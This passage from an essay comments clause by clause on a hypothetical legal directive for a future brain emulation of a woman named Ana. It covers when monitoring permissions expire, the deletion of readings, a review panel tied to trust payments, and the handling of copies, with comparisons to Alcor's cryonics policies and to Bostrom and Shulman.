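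An emulation shouldn't have to send a registered letter to refuse monitoring. Under this clause, delay works in its favour, and the private line gives it something like LoadBear's access to outsiders. The operator still controls the computer, though, and could cut the line or listen in. The clause also can't make the refusal a legal act. It relies on the contract to stop the monitor and on the trust to stop the payments, so it will be weakest where the operator doesn't need the money.

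*7. Expiry. These permissions end thirty days after the emulation first runs, by its own clock. Readings then stay off unless it asks for more. If it still cannot communicate, the panel in clause 9 may allow further periods of thirty days.*

Under this clause, Ana's emulation could have objected without first enduring three months of readings. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, and a permanent choice about a mind that doesn't exist yet would be especially premature. But if the emulation never learned to communicate, the panel could renew the readings for years. The panel would eventually have to ask whether anyone should keep running the emulation at all, and Ana has given no instructions about that.

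*8. Deletion. The monitor must offer the emulation a copy of the records and allow it sixty days, by its own clock, to complain. The monitor and the operator must then erase the readings and any logs from which someone could reproduce them, but keep the record of who agreed to what.*

The delay lets the emulation check whether the monitor exceeded its permission. It also stops anyone from selling the records later or publishing a disguised version. Alcor, for instance, reserves the right to publish technical and medical details of its cases under its policies for removing identities. Backups are harder to handle because the emulation may need its saved states to recover from a crash, but those states also preserve what the readings showed. Encrypting them would help if the emulation held the key, but it couldn't use the key after a crash.

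*9. Review. Three people I have named, and successors they choose, may narrow these permissions, replace the monitor or stop the readings. They may never widen the permissions. My trust will pay the operator only while they certify that it is following this document.*

The panel takes away the wide discretion that cryonics organisations keep. The payment rule resembles a safeguard in Hayworth's story, in which independent evaluators examine each preserved brain, report to the regulator, and certify to the health insurer that full payment is due. But withholding payment could hurt the emulation it is meant to protect, because an unpaid operator may switch the emulation off. The trust should therefore hold enough money to move the emulation to another host, and the contract should require notice before any shutdown. Alcor gives a member's chosen contacts 90 days' notice before ending preservation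 for lack of funds. Even a well-funded panel might lose its authority after 21 years if the trust falls under that limit.

*10. Copies. Each emulation that someone runs from my scan may have the readings in clause 2 when it starts, and then decides for itself. A refusal made before copying counts for every copy. Nobody may run a saved state in order to get a different answer, and the operator must log every run.*

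This clause forbids an operator to ask one copy after another until one consents. It can't prevent readings of one copy from revealing something about another. An operator who starts a copy in secret won't log it, and a copy that has never heard of the panel can't complain to it. Finding such copies would require the power to inspect any computer capable of running one. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need that power, even over privately owned machines, but Ana can't create it by signing a document.
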